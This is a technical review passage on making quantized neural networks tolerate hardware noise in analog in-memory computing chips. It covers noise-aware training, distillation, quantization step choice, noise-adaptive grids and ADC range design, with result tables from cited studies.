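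The noise still influences the gradients, because the error at the network's output comes from the noisy pass. According to Feng and colleagues' analysis, the simplified gradient equals the average of the true one if the noise introduces no systematic bias. For a single draw of the noise, the two can point in substantially different directions. If the omitted part is as large as the simplified gradient and unrelated to it, the angle between the simplified and true gradients is 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.71).

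The simplification also saved time and memory. One training iteration took 0.136 seconds without noise, 0.608 seconds with the simplified gradient and 1.172 seconds with the full gradient. Peak memory was 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0 gigabytes, respectively. The full gradient also gave worse results. In a test with the language model GPT-2, the training loss stayed near 4.0 with the full gradient but reached 0.8 to 1.0 with the simplified one, about the same as training without noise.

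Noise can also replace the straight-through estimator's somewhat arbitrary slope, because the average of many noisy roundings is a smooth curve. *Training Quantised Neural Networks With STE Variants* (Spallanzani, 2022) describes additive noise annealing, which includes the straight-through estimator and its variants as special cases. On CIFAR-10, accuracy depended less on the shape of the smoothing than on how the variants were coordinated across the network. This noise helps train a quantized network and does not represent hardware error.

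### Why the noise favours flat minima

Ordinary training minimizes the loss at the intended weights, but a noisy chip never runs exactly those weights. Let L be the loss and ε a vector of independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. A second-order expansion gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σ εᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ + ½ Σ εᵢεⱼ ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

The first sum averages zero because positive and negative errors are equally likely. In the second sum, the average of εᵢεⱼ is zero for two different weights and σ² for a weight with itself, so

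E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) × trace of H

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. Training with noise therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. In *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) compared the formula with the rise in loss measured in fine-tuned networks and found an error of less than 3%.

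Suppose a network with one weight has two minima. The first has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 10, and the second has a loss of 0.14 and a curvature of 2, with the weight measured in quantization steps. The formula gives these expected losses:

| σ (% of a step) | Sharp minimum: 0.10 + 5σ² | Flat minimum: 0.14 + σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
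| 20 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 30 | 0.550 | 0.230 |

The sharp minimum is better until the noise exceeds 10%, after which the flat one is. A network trained at 20% noise would settle in the flat minimum and do somewhat worse on hardware without noise than it would have in the sharp one. If the curvature were the same everywhere, the penalty would be a constant, and training with noise would lead to the same weights as training without it.

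In a classifier, training can lower the curvature in two ways. For two classes, let z be the score of the correct class minus that of the other, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability that the network gives the correct class. With the usual loss −log p, the curvature along a weight w is

p(1 − p) (∂z/∂w)² − (1 − p) ∂²z/∂w²

The first term shrinks if z, the gap between the two highest scores, depends less on any single weight. It also shrinks as z grows, because p(1 − p) falls from 0.197 at a gap of 1 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. Training with noise therefore rewards large gaps, and noise seldom changes predictions that have them.

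In the early 1990s, Murray and Edwards derived a similar pair of terms for the squared error in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*. They predicted that the first term would spread information evenly across the weights, so that the network would survive the loss of some of them. In simulations, networks trained with more noise lost accuracy more gradually when random weights were removed. The noise was uniform, with a maximum of up to 40% of each weight's size. In a task that involved finding eyes in photographs of faces, accuracy on new faces rose from 67.9% without training noise to 75.4% at the highest noise level, averaged over 35 trained networks.

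Larger modern networks have shown less of this benefit on clean hardware. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on three image collections, and plain weight noise raised test accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. They suspected that the first-order term limited the gain, because it averages zero over many draws but varies a lot between draws. They therefore averaged the gradients at w + ε and w − ε, which cancels this term but doubles the computation. On retinal images, accuracy was 61.7% without noise, 62.3% with plain noise and 66.6% with the paired version. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reviews further results that link parameter noise to flatter solutions.

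Murray and Edwards noted that the expansion is no longer quantitatively valid at 40% noise, and the 30% setting for ternary weights is close to that. Also, when later layers round their sums, the loss changes in jumps and has no useful second derivative. The loss averaged over Gaussian noise is still smooth, so training still favors weights whose neighbors also give a low loss, but the trace formula describes this preference only roughly.

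*Noisy Machines* explains the benefit by writing the expected squared error of a noisy network as the sum of the variance of its output across noise draws and the squared error of its average output. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues measured both parts in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits with 99.19% accuracy without noise. Both grew with noise, and the variance became the larger part when the noise reached about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the weights. Ordinary training doesn't measure the variance, because it runs the network with only one set of weights.

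### How larger weights can defeat the simulated noise

Suppose batch normalization follows a layer, and training doubles all the layer's weights. Batch normalization divides the doubled sums by a doubled standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Each weight now has to change twice as much to have the same effect, which divides the curvature by four. If σ is fixed, the noise penalty falls to a quarter, and training can keep reducing it by making the weights larger.

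Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues described this problem in 2020. When they trained networks with a fixed noise size and unrestricted weights, the weights soon grew because this was the most effective way to lower the loss. Increasing the weights does not help on a chip, where the largest weight always corresponds to the largest conductance of a cell, whatever its value in software. The researchers considered either recalculating the noise from the range of the weights after every update or clipping the weights to a fixed range. They chose clipping because it made training more stable and gave better results.

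Tying the noise to a learned step is an example of the first remedy. If the weights and their scale double, the step doubles too. σ² then rises fourfold while the curvature falls to a quarter, so the penalty doesn't change. For example, if the noise is 10% of a step, a ternary weight of +1 is ten times as large as its noise whether the scale is 0.5, 1 or 100.

Training can still improve the signal in ways that also work on a chip. In the earlier example layer, 90 of the 135 ternary weights were nonzero and weight noise was 12% of the typical sum. If all 135 were nonzero, the typical sum would grow from 30 to 37 units while the weight noise stayed at 3.7 units, or 10% of the sum. When the scale is learned, training can make this change by reducing the scale, which rounds more of the stored weights to +1 or −1.

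MAC noise is harder to scale correctly. If the noise is set to 50% of the output step and training reduces that step from 6 to 3 units, the simulated noise falls from 3 units to 1.5, although more of the sums are clipped. An ADC whose noise is fixed in volts would still add 3 units of noise, which is now 100% of a step. If the noise is added before batch normalization but its size is set by the quantizer afterwards, larger weights can again make it harmless. Specifying MAC noise as a percentage is therefore safe only if the software also checks the noise's size in the units of the physical sum.

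Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) tested this argument in *Walking Noise*. They added noise of a fixed absolute size to the activations of small, unquantized networks, in some experiments to only one layer at a time. They compared networks with unrestricted weights to networks whose weights had to stay between −1 and 1. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 with batch normalization, the unrestricted weights became 13 to 51 times as large as the restricted ones, depending on the layer, and the network with unrestricted weights tolerated more noise. Without batch normalization, the ratio was only 0.6 to 1.7, and restricting the weights made almost no difference to the noise tolerance.

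The position of the noise also had the expected effect. When noise was added directly after a layer with weights, the network could produce much larger values there and became much more robust. At most other positions, batch normalization had already scaled the activations to a standard size, and the tolerance levelled off at a fixed value. A learned quantization step should impose a similar limit, but Borras and colleagues did not test one.

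The table lists their midpoint noise levels, at which accuracy is halfway between its maximum and chance, for noise in all layers at once. Additive noise is in absolute units, and multiplicative noise is a fraction of the activation. Multiplicative noise grows with the activation it disturbs, so larger signals give no advantage against it.

| Network and data | Type of noise | Batch normalization | Midpoint, trained without noise | Midpoint, trained with noise | Increase |
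|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Additive | Yes | 0.20 | 1.95 | 9.8 times |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Additive | No | 0.25 | 1.62 | 6.5 times |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | Multiplicative | Yes | 0.22 | 0.63 | 2.9 times |
| CNN-S, spoken keywords | Additive | Yes | 0.24 | 3.73 | 16 times |
| CNN-S, spoken keywords | Additive | No | 1.85 | 7.89 | 4.3 times |
| CNN-S, spoken keywords | Multiplicative | Yes | 0.34 | 0.77 | 2.3 times |

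Training helped most where larger signals could reduce the effect of the noise, but it also more than doubled the tolerance for multiplicative noise, so the benefit doesn't come only from larger signals. The large increases for additive noise are a poor guide to the benefit on a chip with a limited range of conductances or voltages. The recovered shares that Verhoef and colleagues reported are a better guide, provided that the researchers recalculated the noise from the current step, as their definition implies.

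Networks trained with multiplicative noise in a single layer developed a different defence. With batch normalization, some layers withstood noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while the network lost at most ten points of accuracy. The activations had split into two groups, one around zero and one far from it. Zero multiplied by noise is still zero, so the next layers could use the difference between "zero" and "large" without depending on the exact value. When Borras and colleagues replaced each group with a single value, accuracy barely changed. This defence failed in the last layers, and also when strong additive noise came before the multiplicative noise and shifted the zeros away from zero.

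### Learning from a noise-free teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. These probabilities contain more information than the correct label alone, for example that a picture of a cat also looks a little like a dog. In *Noisy Machines*, the teacher is a noise-free copy of the network. The student starts from the teacher's weights and trains with noise, and its loss compares its output with both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. A "temperature" of 6 flattens these probabilities so that the less likely classes have more influence.

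Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues express weight noise as a fraction η of the range from the lowest to the highest weight. At four bits this range spans 14 or 15 quantization steps, depending on the grid, so an η of 0.07 is about one step. Without retraining, noise at η = 0.073 reduced the accuracy of their 4-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 92.91% to 80.9%. Training with noise raised it to 90.34%, recovering 79% of the lost accuracy. With distillation, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free value up to an η of about 0.07.

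A ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which had clipped but unquantized weights and a clean accuracy of 74.9%, shows the gain over several noise levels:

| η | No retraining | Training with noise | Recovered share | With distillation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.0% | 73.5% | 27% | 74.0% | 52% |
| 0.04 | 64.4% | 70.1% | 55% | 71.4% | 67% |
| 0.06 | 46.3% | 65.3% | 66% | 67.5% | 74% |

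On a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, distillation increased the tolerable η by about 40%, or the tolerable noise variance by a factor of about two, compared with otherwise identical runs without a teacher. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature makes the student's outputs less sensitive to each weight, but they call this an intuition that needs a more formal analysis. Verhoef and colleagues used a teacher when they quantized their networks, but they do not say whether they also used it in the noise training.

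### Noise schedules and wider layers

Strong noise at the start of training can hide the useful part of the gradient. One remedy is to raise the noise gradually, much as Verhoef and colleagues lowered the bit width in stages. A network that already tolerates 10% noise is a good starting point for training at 15%. Borras and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradually increasing the noise was effective.

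Murray and Edwards did the reverse and lowered the noise to 1% as training converged. Strong early noise can steer training towards a broad minimum, and reducing it then lets the weights settle at the lowest point. This is best if the finished network will run with little noise. A network for noisy hardware should finish training at the noise level it will operate at.

Making the layers wider also helps, because a wider layer can represent the same information several times. If a layer had two copies of each input, both with the same weight, independent errors would partly cancel and the relative noise would fall by 29%. Consistent with this, *Noisy Machines* found that a wider LeNet lost less accuracy under noise than the original, while a deeper one lost more. But doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of weights between them, whereas storing each weight in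 two cells reduces the weight noise just as much with only twice as many cells. Wider layers partly make up for the extra weights because they also average converter noise, and training may find a better use for the extra neurons than exact copies.

Training a network with the noise of a specific circuit can keep the accuracy loss small. Yang and colleagues trained networks with the simulated error of their own ADC, which was 0.87 steps. On CIFAR-10, their VGG-8, an image classifier with ternary weights, lost less than 0.4 points compared with its noise-free quantized version. A CIFAR-100 network that Verhoef and colleagues trained with noise lost 4.3 points at a similar level of MAC noise, but its weights and activations were also noisy and its task was harder. Yang and colleagues' figures come from circuit simulations, not a manufactured chip.

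### When the chip's noise differs from the training noise

Small differences in the noise seem to matter little. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues let the noise level vary by 20% over time and from one weight to another. At an average η of 0.1, their distilled ResNet-32 reached 92.86%, almost the same as with smaller variations. The shape of the noise distribution may also matter less than its variance, since the second-order formula depends only on the variance. Zhang, Li and Ju got nearly the same accuracy from training with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, although they tested the finished networks without noise.

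Larger differences are a problem. As the results of Wang and colleagues showed, a network trained at one low noise level loses much of its advantage at higher ones. Their remedy, Variance-Aware Noisy Training, draws the noise level itself at random for each training image:

σ for one image ~ N(α × σ_train, θ)

Here σ_train is the noise level expected on the hardware, α shifts the average, and θ sets how much the level varies. Wang and colleagues looked for values of α and θ that gave the greatest robustness without lowering accuracy at σ_train. An α of 0.45 worked well throughout, and the best θ was roughly 0.4 × σ_train.

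For a σ_train of 0.5, the researchers used a θ of 0.25. The noise level then has a mean of 0.225 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a negative draw has the same effect as a positive one of the same size. The root mean square level is only 0.34, so the network trains with less noise on average than the nominal 0.5, but about one image in seven receives more, sometimes much more.

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again as a share of the ideal area under the accuracy curve.

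| Expected noise σ_train | Fixed training noise | Variable training noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.3 | 79.3% | 97.6% |
| 1.9 | 84.7% | 97.1% |

The method helps little when the expected noise is low, because training then rarely includes strong noise. When the expected noise is 0.5 or higher, the gains are large, and accuracy at that noise level stays within about one point of what ordinary noise training achieves. The same settings worked on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with small images, where the share rose from 38.5% to 89.9% in the example Wang and colleagues highlight. The method adds no training time.

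These noise levels are absolute, as in *Walking Noise*, and ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, so larger signals may account for part of the tolerance at noise several times the training level. Networks trained with either method could enlarge their signals, so the comparison between the methods holds, but the gain might differ in size if the noise scaled with the quantization step.

Designers can also train a network for the worst conditions they expect. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the ADC error grew from 0.87 to 1.06 steps at 70 °C. After retraining for the higher error, VGG-8 lost less than 0.55 points of accuracy, compared with 0.4 at room temperature. A chip that is usually cool would then normally have less noise than its network was trained for.

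### What noise training costs

A network trained with noise can perform slightly worse when run without noise. This happened to the distilled networks in *Noisy Machines* and to the ResNet-18 in the ASiM simulations, which lost 1.3 points. The loss is not inevitable, because mild noise during training can also reduce overfitting, as it did for Murray and Edwards's eye detector.

Too much noise can make training fail. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that a small language model scored highest at a noise setting of 0.067 and that its training collapsed at 0.12. The best noise level for training may therefore be lower than the noise on the chip, and finding it takes several training runs.

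Training with noise also takes longer. *AnalogNets* (2021) trains networks to recognize keywords or detect people in images, and adds a second training stage as long as the first, at a tenth of the learning rate. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues retrained their ResNet-32 for another 150 epochs. Drawing Gaussian numbers adds little time to each iteration, but Feng and colleagues' detailed hardware simulator made an iteration take 4.5 times as long as without noise. Murray and Edwards, however, found that their small networks learned faster at low noise levels.

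The method also depends on knowing the hardware's noise. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) concludes that noise training is the most effective of the protective methods compared, but only if the training noise matches the noise in use. Running the forward passes on the chip itself would avoid the need to model this noise, but according to Klein, the hardware's speed and availability often limit this approach, and it adapts the network to one particular device.

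Finally, training with noise requires access to the training data. A company that buys a trained network to run on an analog chip may not have the data, or the computing power to retrain a large model. It then has to rely on corrections that don't change the weights, such as those of Karfakis and Gupta, or on better hardware.

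## Whether coarser quantization makes a network more tolerant of noise

The evidence is mixed on whether a coarsely quantized network keeps more accuracy under the same physical noise. A coarse grid can absorb physically larger errors because its steps are larger, but this largely reflects the units used to measure error and doesn't show that the network keeps more accuracy. In simulations, a 4-bit ResNet-50 tolerated errors in its memory cells better than an 8-bit one, and a 4-bit ResNet-18 with a suitable step tolerated 34% more noise than its floating-point version. But when training with noise raised the ResNet-18's tolerance about sixfold, quantization gave no further improvement.

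### Weight noise after training with two-valued weights

Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016), in *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, reported an unusually high tolerance for noise. They trained an eight-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with weights restricted to plus or minus the largest weight in the layer. In one version, they chose each weight's sign at random, with probabilities that kept the average equal to the original weight. For example, a weight at half the maximum became positive with a probability of 75%. After training, they added Gaussian noise to the weights. With σ at 55% of the largest weight, the test error rose to 11%, from 8.1% without noise. For ternary weights, this σ would be 55% of a step, nearly twice the highest setting of Verhoef and colleagues, but Merolla and colleagues added no noise to the activations or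 sums.

Random rounding also adds strong noise, however. If the largest weight is 1, rounding a weight w to +1 or −1 in this way adds a variance of 1 − w². Merolla and colleagues calculated that the test noise left 0.68 bits of information per weight, which implies a root mean square weight of about 69% of the maximum. Random rounding therefore added noise of about 73% of the maximum during training, more than the test noise did. The result is as much an example of training with noise as of coarse quantization.

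Other versions of the network support the same conclusion. One trained with clipped but unquantized weights had a test error of 10.0%, which rose to 11.3% when its weights were reduced to two values. Another, trained with its weights raised to a random power at each step, was about as robust as one trained with deterministic two-valued weights. Clipping matters because it makes the weights fill their range. Rounding the weights to three values raised an unclipped network's error to 90%, which is chance level, while the clipped network's error was 11.2%.

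In the noise tests, Merolla and colleagues used the stored full-precision weights, which were not restricted to a coarse grid. They also recomputed the batch-normalization statistics for each distortion, which on a chip would require calibration after programming. Their ImageNet experiments covered rounding and power distortions but not Gaussian noise. Clipping also increased error in those experiments. Early in training, the correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses for 35% of images with clipping and 28.1% without it.

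### The midpoint noise level

A more direct test needs a single measure of tolerance for networks with different bit widths. The midpoint noise level μ of Borras and colleagues serves this purpose. They find it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the accuracy at many noise levels:

accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/k))

Here a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min is usually chance level, and k sets how gradually the curve falls. At σ = μ, a CIFAR-10 network with a peak accuracy of 87% falls to 48.5%, halfway to chance level.

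Few designers would accept such a loss, and the midpoint does not show at what noise level accuracy starts to fall. Suppose two networks have the same midpoint μ and a range of 77 points between peak and chance accuracy. At a noise level of μ/2, the network with k = μ/10 loses about half a point, while the one with k = μ/4 loses about nine.

In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang and colleagues used this measure to compare quantized and floating-point networks on CIFAR-10. They gave weights and activations the same bit width and added Gaussian noise of the same absolute size after every layer. With "constant scaling", all activations share one step, chosen in advance. With "dynamic scaling", each set of activations has its own step. The results below are for networks trained without noise, and the last column divides the midpoint by the step.

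| Network | Bits | Activation step | Accuracy without noise | Midpoint noise level | Midpoint (% of a step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Floating point | – | 87.0% | 0.495 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | Dynamic | 87.3% | 0.452 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.5 | 87.1% | 0.526 | 105 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 8 | 85.7% | 0.625 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | Dynamic | 86.8% | 0.281 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.492 | 98 |
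| ResNet-18 | 4 | 1 | 86.7% | 0.605 | 61 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 8 | 86.5% | 0.665 | 8 |
| VGG-11 | Floating point | – | 87.7% | 0.154 | – |
| VGG-11 | 8 | Dynamic | 87.2% | 0.024 | – |
| VGG-11 | 8 | 0.5 | 84.3% | 0.145 | 29 |
| VGG-11 | 8 | 2 | 76.8% | 0.222 | 11 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | Dynamic | 86.5% | 0.031 | – |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.120 | 24 |
| VGG-11 | 4 | 2 | 78.3% | 0.230 | 12 |

The size of the quantization step affects noise tolerance more than the number of bits does. At a step of 8, the 4-bit ResNet-18 tolerated slightly more noise than the 8-bit one, but at a step of 0.5 it tolerated slightly less. LeNet-5, the smallest network tested, was both more accurate and more robust with 8 bits than with 4. Dynamic scaling also quantizes, but it made every network less robust than its floating-point version.

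Large quantization steps can reduce accuracy. With four bits and a step of 2, VGG-11's midpoint noise rises by 49%, but its accuracy without noise falls by 9.4 points. At a step of 3, its accuracy drops to chance. ResNet-18's accuracy also drops to chance at a step of 10, which is not far above its best setting.

The gain from a large constant step may also come from larger activations. With a step of 8, any activation below 4 rounds to zero, so training has to produce large activations to pass on any information. Noise of a fixed absolute size then matters less, as it did in Borras and colleagues' experiments for networks whose weights grew. Wang and colleagues left the analysis of activation sizes to later work, so this explanation is untested.

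On a chip, the supply voltage limits the largest signal. A 4-bit grid with a step of 8 covers 120 units, and the midpoint of 0.665 is 0.55% of that range. With a step of 0.5, the grid covers 7.5 units, and the midpoint of 0.492 is 6.6% of that. If the hardware mapped each full range to the same voltage, the network with the smaller step would tolerate about twelve times as much noise. A network that leaves most of its range unused could be given a narrower one, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, the figures of 0.665 and 0.495 are not evidence that the 4-bit network would do better on the same analog circuit.

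Training with noise had a much larger effect than coarser quantization. When the training noise matched the test noise, the midpoint rose from 0.286 to 2.59 for LeNet-5, from 0.154 to 2.96 for VGG-11 and from 0.494 to 3.02 for ResNet-18. When Wang and colleagues combined noise training with quantization for LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, the curves for different precisions nearly coincided. They suggest that low precision limits how well a network can fit its data, which offsets any benefit. Quantization did no harm, so a designer can use it to save memory and energy and rely on noise training for robustness.

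### The same cell errors at four and eight bits

The best evidence that coarser quantization helps comes from Xiao and colleagues, who simulated two versions of ResNet-50 on the same kind of memory array. The first had 8-bit weights and activations, rounded after ordinary training. Nvidia had trained the second with 4-bit weights and activations in nearly all layers. Without errors, the floating-point version of the first network classified 77.5% of a 1,000-image sample from ImageNet correctly, and the 4-bit network classified 76.6%. Both simulations used 8-bit ADCs, so the converters did not favour either network.

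The cell errors were proportional to conductance, by the same factor in both networks. The 4-bit network's average conductance was 7.5% of the maximum, compared with 1.95% for the 8-bit network, because a grid with fewer levels cannot represent very small weights. The 4-bit network's average cell error was therefore almost four times as large, yet it lost less accuracy as the errors grew. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the activations, which have only sixteen levels. Many errors are too small to move an activation to another level, so they do not reach the next layer.

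This explanation is incomplete, because rounding lowers the average error only if many activations lie well inside a bin or outside the range. The 4-bit network had also learned to work with large rounding errors, while the 8-bit network was trained without any. Comparing the 4-bit network with one trained at eight bits would separate the effect of the grid from that of the training.

### When extra bits stop paying

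A designer who knows the hardware noise can use it to choose the step. For weights rounded after training, the total error variance is approximately

step²/12 + σ²

where σ is the hardware noise in the same units as the step. Each extra bit shrinks only the first term. The two are equal when the step is √12, or about 3.5, times the hardware noise. Halving the step from there leaves a total error only 12% above the noise floor, the level that no further bits can reduce.

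The next table gives the total error, as a percentage of the largest weight, for three levels of hardware noise. The levels correspond roughly to SRAM with capacitors, carefully written phase-change memory and less precise nonvolatile memories.

| Bits per weight | Hardware noise 1% | Hardware noise 4% | Hardware noise 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ternary) | 28.9 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
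| 4 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

At 15% noise, a fourth bit still reduces the error by an eighth, but a fifth reduces it by only 3%. At 1% noise, even the sixth bit is worthwhile. The error never rises as the grid becomes finer, so in this model a coarse grid saves resources on noisy hardware but does not protect against the noise. The model also exaggerates the error of ternary networks that adapted to their grid during training.

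### NANQ on a flash-memory chip

Chen and colleagues applied this reasoning in *NANQ*, a method for rounding the weights of a finished network without retraining. On their embedded-flash chip, larger weights have more noise, so a uniform grid spends some of its levels where the noise hides the difference between them. NANQ spaces the levels as follows:

1. Program cells to different weight sizes, read them repeatedly and record the noise σ(w) for each size w.
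2. Calculate a density of levels, ρ(w) = 1 / (σ(w) + ε)^γ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and γ sets how strongly the grid responds to the noise. With γ = 0 the grid is uniform.
3. Add up this density from zero to the largest weight and divide the total into equal parts, one for each interval of the grid.
4. Place a level in the middle of each interval and restore the sign of the weight.

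If the noise is proportional to 0.5 + w, it triples between w = 0 and w = 1. With γ = 1 and negligible ε, four intervals then end at 0.16, 0.37, 0.64 and 1, and their levels are at 0.08, 0.26, 0.50 and 0.82. A uniform grid would place the levels at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

Chen and colleagues tested nine vision and language models on the chip with 8-bit activations and averaged the accuracies over three runs. The table gives results for three of the models. For the language model, it gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The bit widths exclude the sign, so a two-bit weight has four possible magnitudes and, with the sign, eight possible values.

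| Bits, without sign | ResNet-20, CIFAR-100: uniform | ResNet-20: NANQ | ViT-Base, ImageNet: uniform | ViT-Base: NANQ | Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity: uniform | Llama-3.2-3B: NANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4% | 19.8% | 34.7% | 73.4% | about 11,100 | 129 |
| 3 | 24.6% | 53.9% | 81.9% | 83.8% | 13.6 | 8.56 |
| 4 | 54.9% | 57.2% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 8.22 | 7.67 |
| 5 | 56.4% | 57.9% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 7.62 | 7.51 |
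| 6 | 57.3% | 57.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 7.50 | 7.48 |
| Digital, unquantized | 62.9% | 62.9% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 6.94 | 6.94 |

On this chip, coarser quantization did not make the networks more robust. Accuracy rose with the number of bits and then levelled off below that of the digital network. ResNet-20 stayed about five points below its digital version, and NANQ gained only 0.3 points between four and six bits. The remaining gap comes from hardware noise and other errors that finer weight quantization cannot remove.

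NANQ gave the best quantized result in 38 of 45 combinations of model and bit width. Its advantage may come from small weights being the least noisy, but also from their being the most common, so a grid with more levels near zero would suit the weights even on hardware without noise. PowerQuant, an existing method that also uses unequal steps, is therefore a better comparison than a uniform grid. At two bits, NANQ beat PowerQuant by an average of 8.05 percentage points on the vision models, but at five or six bits PowerQuant was sometimes slightly ahead.

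Different layers reach the noise floor at different bit widths. Chen and colleagues quantize one layer at a time, add the measured noise and calculate the network's loss at each width. For each layer, they choose the smallest width that achieves at least 90% of the improvement in loss between the lowest and highest widths. The chosen widths, averaged over all weights, are between 3.2 and 3.8 bits depending on the model, or 4.2 to 4.8 bits including the sign.

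These figures depend on the 90% criterion, because the curve flattens gradually. For the language model Pythia-410M, the average was 3.76 bits and the perplexity 22.7. The perplexity was 21.9 at an average of 5.86 bits and 29.7 at 2.72 bits. The figures also depend on the chip's noise. By the variance formula, a chip with half the noise would reach the same balance with about one more bit. Chen and colleagues note that large changes in temperature or aging could require new noise measurements, and that fewer bits save energy or storage only if the hardware and compiler can use the different bit widths.

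### Choosing the range and resolution of the ADC

Designers face the same choice with an ADC, but they can adjust its range as well as its number of bits. For ResNet-50, Xiao and colleagues set the range to cover the middle 99.98% of the sums in a calibration set. With positive and negative weights in paired cells, this range was between 0.01% and 1% of the largest possible one. Seven bits were then enough for high accuracy, although giving every possible sum its own code would have taken about 26. Separate codes for every sum are also of little use when errors in the memory cells exceed one ADC step, because the extra codes then record noise.

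Demasius, Lowa and Murmann, in *A Blueprint for Accurate, Energy-Efficient DNN Inference via Capacitive In-Memory Processing*, object that adjustable ranges are impractical because each column might need a different one, from 0.02% of the full range to nearly all of it. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *PIM-QAT*, likewise argue that accurate scaling before the ADC could use more energy than the rest of the array. Demasius and colleagues instead limit the total size of the weights in each column during training, so that the sums always fit the ADC. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and 128 rows, processing the activations one bit at a time reduced the required ADC resolution from 19 to 12 bits. Limiting the weights reduced it further, to between 7 and 9 bits, without a significant loss of accuracy.

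Demasius and colleagues also require three standard deviations of the noise to fit within half a step, which limits σ to 17% of a step. For a column of 128 cells, their formula then allows a programming error of 0.21% of the cell's range with 4-bit weights and 1.5% with 2-bit weights. This sevenfold difference arises only because the rule defines the error limit in steps. The rule is also stricter than necessary for trained networks. The keyword network of Verhoef and colleagues, with 135 products in most sums, lost only 0.1 points with weight noise of 5%.

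Rounding to coarse levels can remove small errors completely when each possible sum has its own code, as in the bit-serial arrays that ASiM simulates. It reduces a root mean square error of 0.20 counts to 0.11 counts. The benefit disappears when the noise reaches about 0.29 counts, where the remaining errors of a whole count begin to outweigh the small ones that rounding removes.

*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* uses this effect to choose the ADC range. It minimizes the difference between the ADC's output and the exact sum. The usual method minimizes the difference between the ADC's output and its input, which preserves the noise already in the input. The paper's algorithm tries steps that span a whole number of counts, places the thresholds halfway between possible sums and keeps the range with the smallest total error. In a simulated column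 of 256 binary products, this needed three fewer bits and still improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. The advantage shrinks with more noise or longer columns, because the possible sums become harder to tell apart.

During training, Jin and colleagues include the ADC's rounding in the forward pass but leave out its random noise and nonlinearity, which differ from chip to chip. They found that the best ADC resolution to simulate in training depends on the noise of the chip that will run the network, so it may differ from the ADC's nominal number of bits.

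## Larger models and measured chips

Training with noise also helps larger networks tolerate noise. In one set of simulations, it recovered between 78% and nearly all of the accuracy that convolutional and recurrent networks lost to errors in phase-change memory (PCM). But the noise limits of the small ternary networks do not apply to larger networks. An unmodified vision transformer lost about 40 points of accuracy when the average weight error was 3% of the largest weight, whereas the ternary networks lost at most 0.2 points at 5%. Most results for large models come from simulations.

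### Weights stored on a phase-change chip

Joshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 with weight noise of 3.8% of each layer's largest weight, then wrote its 361,722 weights into a PCM chip, using two cells per weight. The measured accuracy was 93.75%, compared with 93.87% for the ordinary network in software. The chip only stored the weights. The researchers read out the conductances and did all the multiplying and adding in software, so the test includes programming error, read noise and drift, but no errors from converters or wires. In a separate simulation, 8-bit converters lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

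With one drift correction per layer, the measured accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day. It stayed above 93.5% when the researchers also recalculated the batch-normalization averages from 2,600 training images. This recalculation corrects each channel separately, so it also removes some of the errors caused by cells drifting at different rates.

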